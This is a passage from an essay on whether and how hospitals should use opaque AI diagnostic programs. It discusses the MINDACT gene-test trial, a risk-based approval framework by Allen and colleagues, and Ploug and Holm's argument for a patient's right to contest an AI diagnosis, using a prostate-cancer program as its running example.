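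It would be more efficient to have the physician and the program assess every man separately, and to choose at random which to follow when they disagree. A European trial called MINDACT did this for a breast cancer test based on the activity of 70 genes. It enrolled 6,693 women and reported its main results in 2016. When the gene test and the usual clinical criteria disagreed about a woman's risk, the trial randomly selected which to use in deciding whether she had chemotherapy. Among women who were high-risk by the clinical criteria but low-risk by the gene test, about 95% of those who went without chemotherapy were alive after five years with no distant spread, compared with about 1.5 percentage points more of those who had it. A woman could use these numbers to decide whether chemotherapy was worthwhile for her, even if her doctor could not say what each gene contributed.

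A similar result would be much more useful to the prostate patient than the 90% figure. His physician could tell him that when she and the program disagree, men who follow the program tend to do better, and by how much. That would justify surgery, even though nobody could explain the output.

Researchers could add a third group of men, whose doctors saw the program's advice with an explanation and then decided for themselves. If these men did better than the men whose doctors simply followed the program, London would have to accept that the explanation was worth having, and if they did worse, his critics would have to accept that it wasn't. The result would apply only to the version of the program and the kind of explanation tested.

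### Using an opaque system under conditions

Hospitals will not have a trial like this for most of the systems they could buy. Allen and colleagues propose that they decide how much caution to apply by looking at the risk of using a system, whether or not anyone can interpret it. A hospital first checks that there is a sound scientific case for the system, then looks for practical, ethical and legal obstacles, such as biased data or incompatible equipment. It then estimates the risk:

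risk = probability of harm × severity of harm × uncertainty,

where uncertainty is 1 divided by the hospital's confidence in its estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1. If its confidence is only 0.5, the risk doubles. The result places the system in one of three categories.

| Category | Example | Approval and oversight | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard use | Writing discharge summaries | No ethics committee, little human oversight | Routine monitoring |
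| Innovative use | Judging urgency in an emergency department | Ethics committee and human review | Comparison with existing care, such as a randomised trial |
| Experimental use | Choosing embryos for IVF | Ethics committee and human review | Early studies of safety and usefulness in real care |

The categories have no numbers assigned to them, so hospitals have to use their judgement. The prostate program would surely count as experimental in the physician's clinic. Half the men it flags there do not have aggressive cancer, the harm from an unnecessary operation can be permanent, and nobody has measured whether its advice helps. She could use it only with an ethics committee's approval and a person checking its output, while researchers collected evidence that might later move it to a lower category.

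The procedure rightly requires more proof when a mistake would be worse, but it has some gaps. Allen and colleagues use the same formula for benefits, so doubtful evidence of a benefit would make the benefit count for more, which can't be what they intend. They also require a patient's consent if he deals with the system directly, but let hospitals introduce administrative systems without it. The prostate program fits neither category well, because the patient never uses it, yet its output may determine whether he has an operation. The procedure also lets a hospital go ahead when experts reasonably disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risks, which seems too permissive for irreversible surgery.

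A procedure for hospitals also gives the patient no way to object. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to contest an AI diagnosis, and that this right determines what they need explained. They argued that patients need to know what data about them the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how the system and the health professionals divided the work.

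The physician could answer all four questions about an opaque program if the developer and the hospital had done the necessary tests. The prostate patient might learn that the developers had tested the program on very few men of his ethnic group, or that his physician had favoured surveillance until she saw the program's output. Either discovery would give him grounds to object, although he could not challenge the program's reasoning.

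A patient's objection would achieve little if the physician only ran the program again. The patient would need a second opinion from a doctor who examined the scan and biopsy without first seeing the program's recommendation.
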